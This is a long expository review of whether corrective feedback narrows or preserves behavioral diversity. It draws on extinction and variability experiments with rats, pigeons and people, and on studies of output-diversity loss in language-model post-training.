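# Does Human Corrective Feedback Suppress or Preserve Behavioral Diversity in Learners?

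## What counts as behavioral diversity and as corrective feedback

Corrective feedback is any signal that a response was wrong or could be better. Examples include a teacher marking an error, an experimenter withholding grain from a pigeon, and a rater preferring one chatbot answer to another. Behavioral diversity is how widely a learner's responses vary in the same situation. Psychologists, language teachers and AI researchers have all asked whether correction reduces diversity, and their evidence is mixed.

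When rewards stop, which psychologists call extinction, animals tend to try more things. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, cite eight studies in which variability rose at first during extinction. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, seem instead to become less varied with training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers to each question from successive versions of one model, Olmo 3. The 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 distinct meanings before the training that makes a model useful as an assistant, and about 1.8 afterwards.

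Neither result should be very surprising. A correction makes one response less likely, and since the learner will still do something, other responses must become more likely. The term "correction" doesn't specify which ones, so the lost probability may spread over several alternatives or concentrate on one.

### Kinds of corrective feedback

Suppose a teacher asks a pupil for a prime number between 10 and 20. The four right answers are 11, 13, 17 and 19. The pupil says 15.

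Suppose a pupil asked for a prime between 10 and 20 answers 15. If the teacher usually gives a sweet for a right answer and this time gives none, the pupil learns at most that 15 was wrong. If right answers earn sweets only some of the time, the pupil can't be sure even of that. A penalty, which is a consequence that makes the response it follows less likely, makes it clear that 15 was wrong but doesn't help the pupil find a prime. If the teacher supplies the answer "13", the pupil has one response that works but no reason to think of 11, 17 or 19. A critique says in words what is wrong with a response and sometimes how to fix it. The critique "15 is divisible by 3" also rules out 12 and 18, and it leaves all four right answers open.

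In comparison feedback, the teacher instead picks the better of two answers. If one answer is 15, which is wrong, and the other is 17, which is right, the choice is easy and informative. But when the answers are 13 and 17, the teacher still has to pick one, even though both are right. A comparison can therefore count against a response that has nothing wrong with it, which matters a good deal for diversity.

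Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, sort feedback partly by whether the person giving it intends to evaluate, instruct or describe. Penalties, withheld rewards and comparisons are evaluative, and a supplied answer is instructive. Descriptive feedback is about features of behavior rather than single instances, so it can apply to responses the learner has not yet made, as the remark about dividing by 3 does. They use "corrective feedback" more narrowly than the definition above, only for cases where a person shows the learner what to do instead. They also point out that language model training relies mostly on pairwise comparisons, which they call "just a very limited way to provide feedback".

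### Variation, selection and the training of models

In the standard account of trial-and-error learning, the learner produces varied behavior and consequences select from it. Edward Thorndike put cats in small puzzle boxes that opened when the cat pressed a bar or slid a latch, with fish as a further reward. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts that the cats generally got out faster over time, and that Thorndike concluded success had automatically strengthened the acts that led to it. B. F. Skinner later treated this process as a second kind of selection, after natural selection. *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* quotes him as saying that it needs "a supply of behavior" to work on. Nergaard and Holth observe that without continued sources of variation, selection could only narrow what is already there.

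Correction can narrow the range of behavior by eliminating a response, or widen it by prompting new attempts. Many disagreements about feedback and diversity seem less stark when we consider which of these effects each experiment measured.

This account also fits machine learning reasonably well. A policy is the set of probabilities with which an AI agent or model chooses each possible action or output. For a language model, these are the probabilities of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Drawing outputs from the policy produces variation, and training selects by changing the probabilities.

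In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) divide the training of language models into three phases. In the first, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained as an assistant. In the second, supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write example answers, and training makes those answers more likely. Only the third phase, learning from feedback, includes answers marked as wrong or inferior.

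That third phase takes several forms. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A person need not score every answer. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics problems with a program that gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. In preference training, human or AI raters choose between outputs, and the model learns to produce outputs more like the chosen ones. Developers may train a second model to predict the raters' choices and use its predictions as the score, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or train the original model directly on the compared outputs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO).

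In this setting, withholding a reward can act as a penalty. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an answer that scores 0 changes nothing, while one that scores −1 becomes less likely. But Zhu and colleagues note that common algorithms rescale the scores so that each batch averages zero. If half the answers in a batch earn 1 and half earn 0, their scores become +0.5 and −0.5, so the answers that earned 0 become less likely.

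Supervised fine-tuning supplies right answers, but not in response to anything the model did, so it is closer to demonstration than to correction. The distinction matters because fine-tuning can also reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 models trained to reason step by step lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity of meaning during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also reports that outputs were already very similar after that first stage. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant therefore can't show, on its own, how corrective feedback affected diversity.

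In psychology, reinforcement makes a behavior more likely and punishment makes it less likely, while "positive" and "negative" mean only that something is added or taken away, as *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* explains. In negative reinforcement, for example, a driver fastens a seat belt to stop the alarm and fastens it sooner next time. People outside the field often take the term to mean punishment, which *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* attributes to the everyday sense of "negative". Zhu and colleagues use "negative reinforcement" to mean lowering the probability of wrong answers. A psychologist would call this punishment, and the word "penalty" avoids the confusion.

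### Measures of diversity

Most measures of diversity are based on entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread across responses. If p is the probability of each response, entropy is H = −Σ p log p. It is zero when one response is certain and highest when all are equally likely. *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, a study of rats poking their noses into holes, uses this formula with base-2 logarithms, so its scale runs from 0 to 4.32 bits, the value for 20 equally likely options. With natural logarithms, the exponential of entropy gives an effective number of responses, which is easier to picture. A learner with an effective number of 3 is as varied as one choosing evenly among three responses.

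Researchers who study variability in animals usually report a U-value, which is entropy divided by the largest value it could take. A pigeon that pecks four times on two keys can produce 16 sequences, so

U = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 16

and the result lies between 0 (one sequence every time) and 1 (all 16 equally often). Nergaard and Holth object to reading it as a measure of unpredictability. The formula contains only frequencies, not order. A pigeon that ran through the 16 sequences in a fixed cycle would score a perfect 1, and anyone who had watched it for a while could predict every peck.

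Counting distinct responses is less useful for written answers, because two texts can make the same point in entirely different words. Researchers instead measure semantic distance. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Karouzos and colleagues average the distance over all pairs of answers to a question, where 0 means two answers coincide and 1 means they are unrelated. They also use the embeddings to compute an effective number of different answers, which is where the 3.4 and 1.8 came from.

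The choice of measure can reverse a finding. On a story-writing task, the same researchers found that the step-by-step reasoning model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 compared with the base model, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, meaning the stories became more similar in content. The result also depends on which outputs are compared. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on feedback reduced the variety of answers to a single prompt more than the variety across different prompts. Behavioral diversity, as defined above, concerns the variety of answers to a single prompt.

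The last measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers to a problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With 10 answers, 3 of them correct, and k = 2, it is 21/45, so pass@2 is about 0.53. The result is then averaged over problems. Their programming model Codex solved 28.8 percent of a set of problems with one attempt each and 70.2 percent with 100.

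Large values of k favor variety. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a sampling temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8 (a higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so samples differ more). Two hypothetical models illustrate why. One solves every problem half the time, and the other always solves half the problems and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but at k = 10 the first scores above 99 percent and the second still scores 50. Pass@k is therefore a fair test of whether training has removed ways of reaching a solution, but a poor test of whether the solutions differ, since a model that gave the same correct answer to each problem every time would have a perfect score at every k.

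### Lost errors and lost alternatives

When computed over all of a learner's responses, none of these measures separates good variety from bad. Acceptable diversity is the spread among only the responses that are correct or good enough. A small example shows how much acceptable diversity can differ from diversity over all responses.

A learner gives response A with probability 0.4, B with 0.3 and C with 0.3. A and B are acceptable, and C is wrong. The effective number of responses is 2.97. If correction eliminates C, and A and B share its probability in proportion to their original probabilities, the effective number drops to 1.98, a loss of a third. Diversity among the acceptable responses is unchanged, because the ratio of A to B is still 4 to 3.

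| What happens | A | B | C | D | Effective number, all responses | Effective number, acceptable responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before correction | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 2.97 | 1.98 |
| C goes, A and B share its probability | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| C goes, and B nearly goes with it | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| B goes, and a new error D replaces it | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.97 | 1.00 |

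The third row shows what one might fear from a teacher who always supplies A as the answer. In the last row, total diversity stays the same even though the learner loses one of two good responses. So a fall, a rise or no change in total diversity does not by itself show whether feedback did harm.

Real data contain both kinds of loss. Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic distance among all answers and among correct answers only, on six tasks with checkable results. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83 percent of the drop in diversity remained among the correct answers, so most of it was a real narrowing. On one programming test, less than 10 percent remained, so nearly all the lost variety consisted of errors. The mathematics tasks fell between, at 57 to 64 percent. These percentages are probably less precise than they appear, because the calculation needs at least two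 correct answers per problem, and a weak base model often doesn't produce two on harder problems.

Quality filters can also hide a loss of diversity. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, proposed "effective semantic diversity", which in its simplest form is the number of distinct valid outputs divided by the number of attempts. Models with preference training scored lower than others on some ordinary diversity measures but higher on this one. Among valid programs, however, they produced more duplicates than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. They scored higher on the new measure because many more of their programs ran. Suppose one model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work and all 8 differ, and another writes 32, of which 28 work but only 14 differ. The second offers more usable variety per attempt, 14 programs against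 8, but its working programs are far more repetitive. Variety per attempt matters to a user who wants many ideas quickly, but acceptable diversity in the sense above concerns how much the working programs differ, and by that standard preference training made these models less diverse.

Programs and prime numbers can be checked with a fixed test, but stories can't, and Shypula and colleagues had a language model score each story's quality and weighted the distance between two stories by their scores. If the model favors conventional stories, an unusual story adds little to the measured diversity, and a writer who gives up unusual stories may appear to have lost almost none.

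## Animals and people whose rewards stop

Extinction, in which a response stops earning its usual reward, gives the learner about as little information as correction can. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell, in *Effect of Reward Probability on Spatial and Temporal Variation* (2010), call the increase in variation during extinction the best-established generalization about variation, citing studies of pigeons, rats and people. In other experiments, though, the form of the behavior hardly changed when the rewards stopped. Both results appear to be right, and a 2001 experiment largely explains how they can be.

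### Rats at a long slot

Antonitis (1951), in *Response variability in the white rat during conditioning, extinction, and reconditioning*, gave rats food for poking their noses anywhere along a horizontal slot 50 cm long. The rats could poke at any point, but as training went on they confined their pokes to one or a few places. When Antonitis stopped the food, the pokes spread out again.

The narrowing during training matters as much as the spread that followed. Every poke along the slot earned food, so the diversity the rats lost was acceptable. They probably narrowed because a rat that happened to find food at one spot became a little more likely to return there, earned food there again, and so had less occasion to try the rest of the slot. A trainer who praises every good response could produce a narrow learner in the same way, without asking for one.

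The spread of responses during extinction is harder to classify. Every location was acceptable under the training rule, so by that standard the rats recovered some of the variety they had lost. But no response was rewarded during extinction, so under that rule there were no acceptable responses to vary among. Extinction can bring neglected responses back into use, but the animal benefits only if one of them is later rewarded.

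Stahlman and colleagues give two reasons for caution about comparisons between training and extinction. The first is that researchers have usually measured variation in the same feature that determined whether a response earned a reward. Devenport (1984), for example, rewarded rats for entering the odd-numbered arms of an eight-arm maze. In extinction the rats entered even-numbered arms more often, which may mean only that rewards no longer restricted them to the odd ones. This explanation hardly applies to Antonitis's rats, because their food never depended on location. The second reason, which does apply to them, is that the overall supply of food and the pace of responding also change when rewards stop, and either change might affect how much an animal's responses vary.

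### Patterns that survive extinction

Schwartz (1981) rewarded pigeons for pecking two keys four times each, in any order. There are 70 such sequences, but each bird came to favor one. Most birds in this task settle on four pecks at one key followed by four at the other. When the rewards stopped, the birds pecked less but kept their favored sequences. Nevin (1967) reported similar persistence in animals' learned visual discriminations.

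Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs (2001), in *Stability and Variability in Extinction*, aimed to reconcile such findings with those like Antonitis's. They put rats in a chamber with a lever on either side of the food dispenser and a key at the opposite end. Each trial consisted of three responses on any of these, giving 27 possible sequences. One group earned food only for pressing the left lever, then the key, then the right lever. A second group had to vary, earning food for a sequence only if it made up no more than 5 percent of the rat's sequences. A third group, the yoked control, got food in the same pattern as the varying rats, whatever sequences it produced.

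The key was deliberately placed in an inconvenient position to make some sequences more laborious than others. Even the varying rats therefore favored some sequences, so their behavior could become either more or less even in extinction. If all three devices had been equally convenient, these rats might have used all 27 sequences about equally from the start, leaving no room for variability to increase.

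By the end of training, the repeating rats produced their one rewarded sequence most of the time. The yoked rats favored easy sequences, such as three presses of the same lever, but used more sequences than the repeating rats. The varying rats spread their responses most widely, though they seldom ended a sequence on the key, which was farthest from the food.

The researchers then ran four sessions without food. Responding fell to a low level in all three groups. The most common sequences during training remained the most common, and the overall order of frequency stayed much the same, but the rarest sequences made up a slightly larger share than before. This happened whether the rats had learned to repeat sequences, learned to vary them, or earned food either way.

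The same data can look both stable and more variable, depending on the measure. Suppose a rat produces its favorite sequence 80 percent of the time and divides the rest equally among the other 26. In extinction the favorite drops to 70 percent, and each of the other sequences becomes one and a half times as common as it was. The U-value, which is based on entropy, rises from 0.35 to 0.48, so by that measure the rat's behavior has become more variable. But the favorite is still about 60 times as common as any other sequence, so the rat has also kept its habit.

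On this account, Schwartz saw the habit persist because he looked at dominant sequences. Antonitis measured spread, which even a few pokes far from the usual spot can increase a good deal. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this probably isn't the whole explanation, but it removes the apparent contradiction.

In the 2001 experiment, rats trained to vary were still more variable during extinction, when rewards had stopped, than rats trained to repeat. Variability increased more from training to extinction in the rats trained to repeat, which had far more room to change.

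Some of the rare responses that appear in extinction are old ones. *Extinction Induced Resurgence* (Epstein, 1985) quotes an earlier account in which relaxing reward increases the influence of an animal's distant past relative to its recent past. The account describes this effect as "more or less transient" and reports that it was often noticed while training pigeons. When a bird's latest response stopped earning food, earlier responses generally came back. A learner in extinction may therefore look inventive when it is partly repeating earlier behavior. How much useful variety emerges would then depend on what the learner had done before.

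### Rewards that become rarer

Most correction leaves some rewards in place. A pupil whose teacher marks half the answers wrong still gets credit for the other half. Experiments that make reward less likely are therefore in some ways closer to correction than extinction experiments, which stop rewards entirely.

Gharib, Derby and Roberts (2001) proposed, based on work with rats, that the form of a response varies more when an animal expects less reward. This makes sense because an animal with a poor source of food loses little if a new way of responding fails and has more to gain from finding a better source.

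Stahlman and colleagues tested the rule on six pigeons that pecked a colored circle on a touchscreen. Each peck had a one-in-five chance of ending the trial. The bird then got food with a probability that depended on the color: 100, 35.3, 12.5, 4.4, 1.5 or 0.6 percent. Because the colors appeared in random order within each session, the birds' recent supply of food and general pace of pecking were the same for every color. This avoids the main problem with comparing training and extinction.

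The sideways spread of the pecks did not detectably change between a 100 percent and a 12.5 percent chance of food. It rose clearly at 4.4 percent and somewhat more below that. The time between pecks also became more variable as food became less likely. The birds hit the circle about equally often whatever its color, and the sideways effect was even clearer among the pecks that missed, which never earned food. The wider spread is therefore hard to attribute to reward having less control over where the birds aimed.

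The duration of individual pecks, however, varied no more when food was unlikely, contrary to the rule as Gharib and colleagues first stated it. The vertical spread of the pecks was greatest at 100 percent, probably because birds that were sure of food drifted toward the hopper below the screen. Whether rarer reward "increases variation" therefore depends partly on which feature of a response the experimenter measures.

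The size of the reward also affects how much behavior varies. In *The modulation of operant variation by the probability, magnitude, and delay*, Stahlman and Blaisdell (2011) gave birds either a 12.5 or a 4.4 percent chance of food, with either 2.8 or 25.2 seconds at the grain hopper. When the chance and the amount were both low, the standard deviation of the pecks' horizontal position was 57.2 screen units. It averaged 41.2 in the other three conditions, which did not differ reliably from one another. A large reward was evidently enough to keep the birds' pecking narrow even when food was unlikely. In a second experiment, a four-second delay before the food also made pecking more variable.

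Stahlman and Blaisdell present these results as a challenge to Neuringer's (2004) judgment that the effects of infrequent reward are "small and inconsistent". The challenge has some merit, since the effect recurred under controlled conditions. But each of these two experiments on reward probability used only six birds, and cutting the chance of food from certainty to one in eight had no measurable effect. Herrnstein (1961) had even found the reverse, with more variation when every response earned food than when only some did, although Kinloch, Foster and McEwan (2009) note in *Extinction-Induced Variability in Human Behavior* that nobody had replicated his result.

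Some of the inconsistency may come from what the animals had to do for their food. Grunow and Neuringer (2002) trained four groups of rats, each of which had to meet a different minimum level of variability. At first, every sequence that met the group's minimum earned food. Later, food was available about once a minute at most, and finally about once every five minutes. As food became rarer, variability rose slightly in the group with the most lenient requirement, whose behavior was fairly repetitive. It fell slightly in the group that had to vary the most and did not change in the other two. These shifts were statistically significant but small compared with the differences among the groups, which lasted throughout.

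Rarer reward seems to weaken whatever pattern the reward was maintaining, so a repetitive animal becomes a little more varied and a varied animal a little less so. If people are similar, a teacher who starts praising less often might lead a repetitive pupil to vary their work a little more, but could also make an inventive pupil slightly less inventive.

This result seems to conflict with the 2001 experiment, in which rats trained to vary became slightly more variable when food stopped altogether. Timing may explain the difference. An animal that gets no food may keep responding for only a few sessions at most, while one that still gets occasional food can go on indefinitely. Grunow and Neuringer may have measured where behavior settles, and the extinction experiment a short-lived reaction to the loss of food.

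Rats can also learn whether to vary or repeat their behavior when they miss rewards. Hopson, Burt and Neuringer (2002) alternated, without any signal, between periods in which rats earned food for unusual sequences of four lever presses and periods in which only four presses of the left lever earned food. The rats became more varied when variety began to earn food and more repetitive when repetition did. If missed rewards simply provoked variety, the rats should have become more varied after both kinds of switch. With the right experience, a learner can evidently respond to failure by returning to one reliable response.

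### People earning points

Kinloch and colleagues found only two earlier experiments on extinction and variability in people, with conflicting results. Morgan and Lee (1996) gave participants points for pressing a space bar if they had waited long enough since the last press. When the points stopped, the waits became more variable. Maes (2003) had participants type sequences on three keys and displayed the word "correct" when a sequence was different enough from their earlier ones. When this feedback stopped, participants met the standard for variety less often.

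Kinloch and colleagues suspect that Maes's result comes from his design, because he rewarded variety itself and then measured how it changed. If extinction weakens the rewarded pattern, variety would be expected to fall. But the three sequences that Maes's participants had used least under feedback became roughly two to three times as common afterwards, much as in the rats. Part of that rise could be chance, because a sequence that happens to be rare in one run of 300 trials will tend to be less rare in the next.

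In their first experiment, Kinloch and colleagues repeated Morgan and Lee's procedure with eleven adults. They told participants to earn as many points as possible by pressing the space bar, and didn't mention waiting. Five participants had a series of required waits, such as 5, 10 and 20 seconds, and six had a single one. All then had a ten-minute session in which no press earned points. Every participant's timing became more variable than toward the end of the rewarded sessions, with both longer pauses and quicker presses. Two people waited more than 200 seconds at some point.

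In the second experiment, twelve adults drew rectangles on the screen with a mouse. Points again depended on waiting, and the size of the rectangle was irrelevant. Most participants' rectangles still became more uniform in size, as measured by the diagonal, while points were coming in. In extinction, both the waits and the diagonals became more variable. (The paper's abstract states that the diagonals did not, but the results section reports a statistically significant increase.) A feature that had no effect on reward therefore varied less during reward and more after it stopped, which is close to what Antonitis saw at his slot.

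In the third experiment, with another twelve adults, the points depended on the length of the diagonal instead of the wait. Both features again varied more during extinction.

The effect of history was less consistent. In the first two experiments, participants who had worked under several required waits became more variable in their timing than those who had worked under only one, contrary to what Morgan and Lee had found. In the third experiment, working under several required lengths had no such effect. Kinloch and colleagues plausibly suggest that someone who has to wait 5 seconds, then 10, then 20 is in effect earning points for changing the wait. Participants in the third experiment did not have to change what they drew, because very large rectangles satisfied every requirement. The screen also limited how long a diagonal could be, and every participant reached that limit in extinction,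 which may have hidden a difference between the groups.

Variety during extinction may depend on practice with several responses or simply on how often responses had earned points, and the design can't separate these explanations. In the first experiment, three of the participants with a single required wait had earned points on only 1 to 3 percent of their presses, so they may barely have noticed when the points stopped. In the third experiment, more than 88 percent of responses had earned points, so both groups lost frequent rewards when extinction began. Extinction lasted only one ten-minute session, so the experiments also don't show how long the extra variety would have persisted.

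### What withheld reward should do to a learner

These experiments suggest that withholding reward as corrective feedback will make a learner's behavior modestly more varied for a limited time. The learner should still favor the same response, while rare and long-abandoned responses make up a slightly larger share of its behavior. A learner used to varying its responses should end up more varied than one drilled in a single response, though the drilled learner's variety may increase more. If learners respond as pigeons do, an occasional missed reward should have very little effect.

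A learner that keeps earning nothing will also respond less, and this can outweigh the gain in variety. Suppose an animal makes 100 responses in a session, 5 percent of them unusual, and after rewards stop it makes 20, 10 percent of them unusual. Its behavior has become more variable, but it has made two unusual responses instead of five. A language model in training answers every prompt, so it can't respond less in this way, and this part of the prediction may not carry over.

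Ordinary correction also differs from extinction in that good responses still bring rewards. Behavior should therefore become more varied only until the learner finds a response that works. It can then narrow again around that response, as Antonitis saw during training, even if many others would have worked as well.

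## Pigeons rewarded for varying

Extinction makes behavior more varied only for a while. A trainer who wants lasting variety could try rewarding it. Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly (1969) reported doing this with two dolphins (the paper's title uses "porpoise"). In each session, the trainer waited until the animal did something nobody had seen it do before, then rewarded that act for the rest of the session. The animals came to produce new jumps, turns and ways of swimming, including some that nobody had seen in their species.

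Goetz and Baer (1973) rewarded preschool children for each kind of block construction only the first time it appeared in a session. The children built a growing range of forms, some of them new. When Goetz and Baer rewarded repetition instead, the children built the same form over and over.

In the dolphin study, observers had to decide on the spot what counted as new, and they had trouble telling one act from another because the dolphins' behavior became so elaborate. The children's rewards included spoken comments, which may have told them to vary. Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, argues that a close reading of the 1969 report leaves it questionable whether the trainers rewarded novelty directly. Experiments with pigeons pecking two keys avoid most of these problems, because a computer can compare each sequence of pecks with earlier ones and nobody explains the task to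 the birds.

### A penalty for the fifth peck

In Schwartz's task, pigeons earned food by pecking each of two keys four times, in any order. A grid of lights helped them keep track. Each left peck moved a light one column across and each right peck moved it one row down, so four of each moved it from the top left corner to the bottom right. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. After 40 sessions, the birds still failed about a third of their trials.

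Schwartz then required the order to differ from the one on the previous trial, and only 36 percent of trials now earned food. To check whether the birds had become too used to repeating themselves, he tried untrained birds, which also failed. He then taught birds to alternate between LLLLRRRR and RRRRLLLL before introducing the rule, and they failed too. According to *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement* (1982), his report on these experiments, no pigeon produced more than a few different sequences or earned more than half the possible rewards.

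He concluded that reward cannot produce variability, and he explained the earlier successes in other ways. The children might have been following the experimenters' comments. The dolphins might have varied their behavior because their rewards stopped whenever they did nothing new, which would make their inventiveness an effect of extinction.

Page and Neuringer (1985) suspected the fifth-peck rule. Eight pecks on two keys can form 2⁸ = 256 sequences, and the number with exactly four on each key is

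C(8, 4) = 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

A bird that pecked at random would therefore vary its behavior but still meet the four-and-four requirement on only about 27 percent of trials. When Page and Neuringer simulated such a bird, it earned food on 29 percent of trials, slightly less often than Schwartz's real pigeons.

The table shows what several strategies would earn in the long run if each sequence had to differ only from the one before.

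| What the bird does | Trials rewarded, with the fifth-peck penalty | Trials rewarded, without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pecks at random | 27% | over 99% |
| Repeats LLLLRRRR every time | 0% | 0% |
| Alternates LLLLRRRR with all left pecks | 50% | 100% |
| Alternates LLLLRRRR with RRRRLLLL | 100% | 100% |

With the penalty in place, a bird that knew only one acceptable sequence could earn food on at most half its trials, by alternating that sequence with a mistake. None of Schwartz's birds did better than that. Random variation would have earned a bird about half as much food as alternating.

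Page and Neuringer dropped the penalty and let the birds complete all eight pecks in any combination. The birds earned food on more than 90 percent of trials. When Page and Neuringer restored the penalty, the birds failed much as Schwartz's birds had. Schwartz reviewed the new evidence in 1988 and agreed that reward could produce random-looking behavior in pigeons.

A trainer can therefore reward variety with one rule and remove the benefit of varying with another. Under Schwartz's rules, 186 of the 256 sequences were errors, so a bird that experimented freely would mostly have made errors. Similarly, if a teacher asks for original sentences but deducts marks for every mistake, pupils may find it safest to reuse a sentence they know is correct.

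Page and Neuringer's results are less clear on whether the penalty reduced variety. Nergaard and Holth point out that in the first experiment the share of different sequences was nearly the same with and without the penalty, although the birds without it had to differ from their last five sequences and the others from only the last one. In the second experiment, variety was higher with the penalty. Page and Neuringer's explanation was that, without the penalty, birds needed little variety to differ from a single previous sequence. That seems reasonable, but it means that the penalty's clearest effect was on how much reward the birds earned. Schwartz's experiments were a poor test of whether reward can produce variety, because his rules rewarded so little of it.

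### Schedules that reward difference

Page and Neuringer used a requirement called a lag schedule. Under lag 5, a sequence earns food only if it differs from each of the last five. When they raised the lag from 5 to 50, the share of different eight-peck sequences increased until lag 25 and then fell slightly.

A lag schedule sets only a minimum level of variation. An animal can satisfy lag 1 by alternating two sequences and lag 2 by cycling through three, and animals often do. Doing the same under lag 50 would take a cycle of 51 sequences, with a U-value of about 0.71 on eight-peck trials. Pigeons appear unable to remember such a cycle. *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* (Neuringer and Jensen, 2012) reports that pigeons under lag 50 instead behave much like a random generator, so they sometimes repeat a recent sequence by chance and lose the reward.

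Machado (1993) rewarded pigeons for whichever pecks or sequences of pecks they had made least often. When the schedule counted single pecks, the birds alternated left and right. When it counted pairs, they settled into a repeating LLRR pattern, which contains all four possible pairs equally often. When it counted groups of three, an eight-peck cycle would have contained every group equally often, but the birds never found it and their pecking became random-like. A modest demand for variety may therefore produce only a longer routine, and to get unpredictable behavior, the trainer has to demand more than the learner can keep track of.

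Schedules like Machado's are called frequency-dependent because the reward depends on how common a response has been. In an early example, Blough (1966) rewarded pigeons for the timing of their pecks. He divided the possible waits between pecks into 16 ranges, sized so that a bird pecking at random moments would use them equally often. A peck earned food only if the wait before it fell in the range that the bird had used least over its last 150 pecks. The birds came close to the random pattern, although they produced too many very short waits and tended to follow long waits with long ones.

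Threshold schedules are a little less strict. Denney and Neuringer (1998) gave rats food for any sequence of four lever presses that made up less than a set small share of the rat's recent sequences. After each reward the computer multiplied all its running counts by 0.95, so a sequence counted half as much after about 14 more rewards. A rat could therefore earn food for a sequence it had once used often, if it had stopped using it for long enough.

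### The yoked control and the colored lights

Rewarding variety involves withholding food whenever an animal repeats itself, and withholding food can itself make behavior more varied. To separate the two effects, Page and Neuringer used a yoked control. A computer recorded which trials earned food while a pigeon worked under lag 50, then gave the same bird food in the same pattern across trials, regardless of what it pecked.

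The pigeons became much more repetitive when the computer replayed the rewards. Their variety rose when lag 50 returned and fell again under a second replay. The birds got the same amount of food at the same points in both conditions, so neither occasional reward nor short runs without food can explain the difference. The connection between food and what the bird had just done must have mattered. Other laboratories have repeated this result many times.

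Signals can also control when pigeons vary their behavior. Page and Neuringer trained pigeons to repeat one sequence, LRRLL, when the keys were lit in one color, and to produce a sequence different from their last ten when the keys were lit in another. The birds learned to do both, and they reversed their behavior when the experimenters swapped the colors.

Pigeons might find the color that calls for varying easy to recognize only because the other color calls for one fixed sequence. Denney and Neuringer therefore gave 20 rats one signal when they had to vary to get food and another when food came on a yoked schedule, whether or not they varied. The rats varied more under the first signal, and the difference was greatest just after the signals changed. Without any signals, the rats settled at the same intermediate level of variation throughout.

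Animals can also learn to keep their variation within limits. Mook, Jeffrey and Neuringer (1993) rewarded rats for varying their four-press sequences, but only when the sequence began with two right presses. The rats mostly kept to such sequences. The reward preserved acceptable diversity while removing errors, which is usually the goal of correction. The limit was easy to learn because only the last two presses could vary. In Schwartz's task, by contrast, a bird had to keep count on both keys, because whether a peck was an error depended on every peck before it.

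People can learn more complicated boundaries from very little information. Ross and Neuringer (2002) asked volunteers to earn points by drawing rectangles on a computer screen. The volunteers got no further instructions, and the only feedback was whether a drawing had earned a point. Each volunteer had to vary two features of the rectangles and keep the third roughly constant. One group, for instance, had to vary location and shape but not size. All three groups learned to do what their rule required, though many of the volunteers could not say what the rule was.

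### Whether reward acts on variety itself

Neuringer concludes from such results that variability is an operant dimension, meaning a property of behavior, like force or speed, that rewards can directly raise or lower. He also suggests that animals have something like an internal random generator, which they learn to use when unpredictable behavior is rewarded.

His critics accept that lag schedules produce variety but offer a simpler explanation, in which rewards strengthen particular responses and missed rewards weaken them, without variety itself being rewarded. Suppose a pigeon under lag 1 pecks LLRR and gets food. The food makes LLRR more likely, so the bird repeats it. The repetition earns nothing, and LLRR weakens until another sequence appears. That sequence earns food, becomes more likely, and then stops earning food when the bird repeats it.

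Machado proposed an account of this kind, in which the schedule keeps strengthening the weakest responses and weakening the strongest. Barba later developed it into his balance hypothesis. Nergaard and Holth likewise argue that "direct extinction of repetition" describes the process better than direct reward of variability. They add that the learned units may be smaller than a whole sequence, such as single pecks or switches between keys. Machado (1997) found that rewarding pigeons for switching keys a certain number of times was enough to make their eight-peck sequences more varied.

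The proposed cycle is hard to see in sequences of pecks on two identical keys. *Variability as an Operant?* (Holth, 2012) described an experiment with responses that are easier to tell apart. Four rats could press a left lever, a right lever or a wooden lever, or poke their noses into a hole. A response produced water if the rat had made all three other responses since it last made that one. The rats learned to cycle through the four responses, and by session 56 nearly every response produced water.

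Holth then hung a chain from the ceiling as a fifth option and extended the requirement to include it. In the record he presents, the rat pulled the chain almost immediately and got water. It then pulled the chain several more times without reward, more and more slowly, until it had gone back through the other four responses. The next pull brought water again, and another burst of pulling followed. Sixteen sessions later, the rat mixed all five responses irregularly. Anyone who saw only those late sessions might well have concluded that the rat was good at behaving randomly.

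Neuringer's own data show signs of the same process. Reward encouraged repetition even when the animals had to vary to earn it. After a rewarded sequence, they tended to begin the next one on the key or lever where they had just finished, and after an unrewarded sequence they tended to switch. In another of his experiments, pigeons were more likely to repeat a whole four-peck sequence if it had just earned food.

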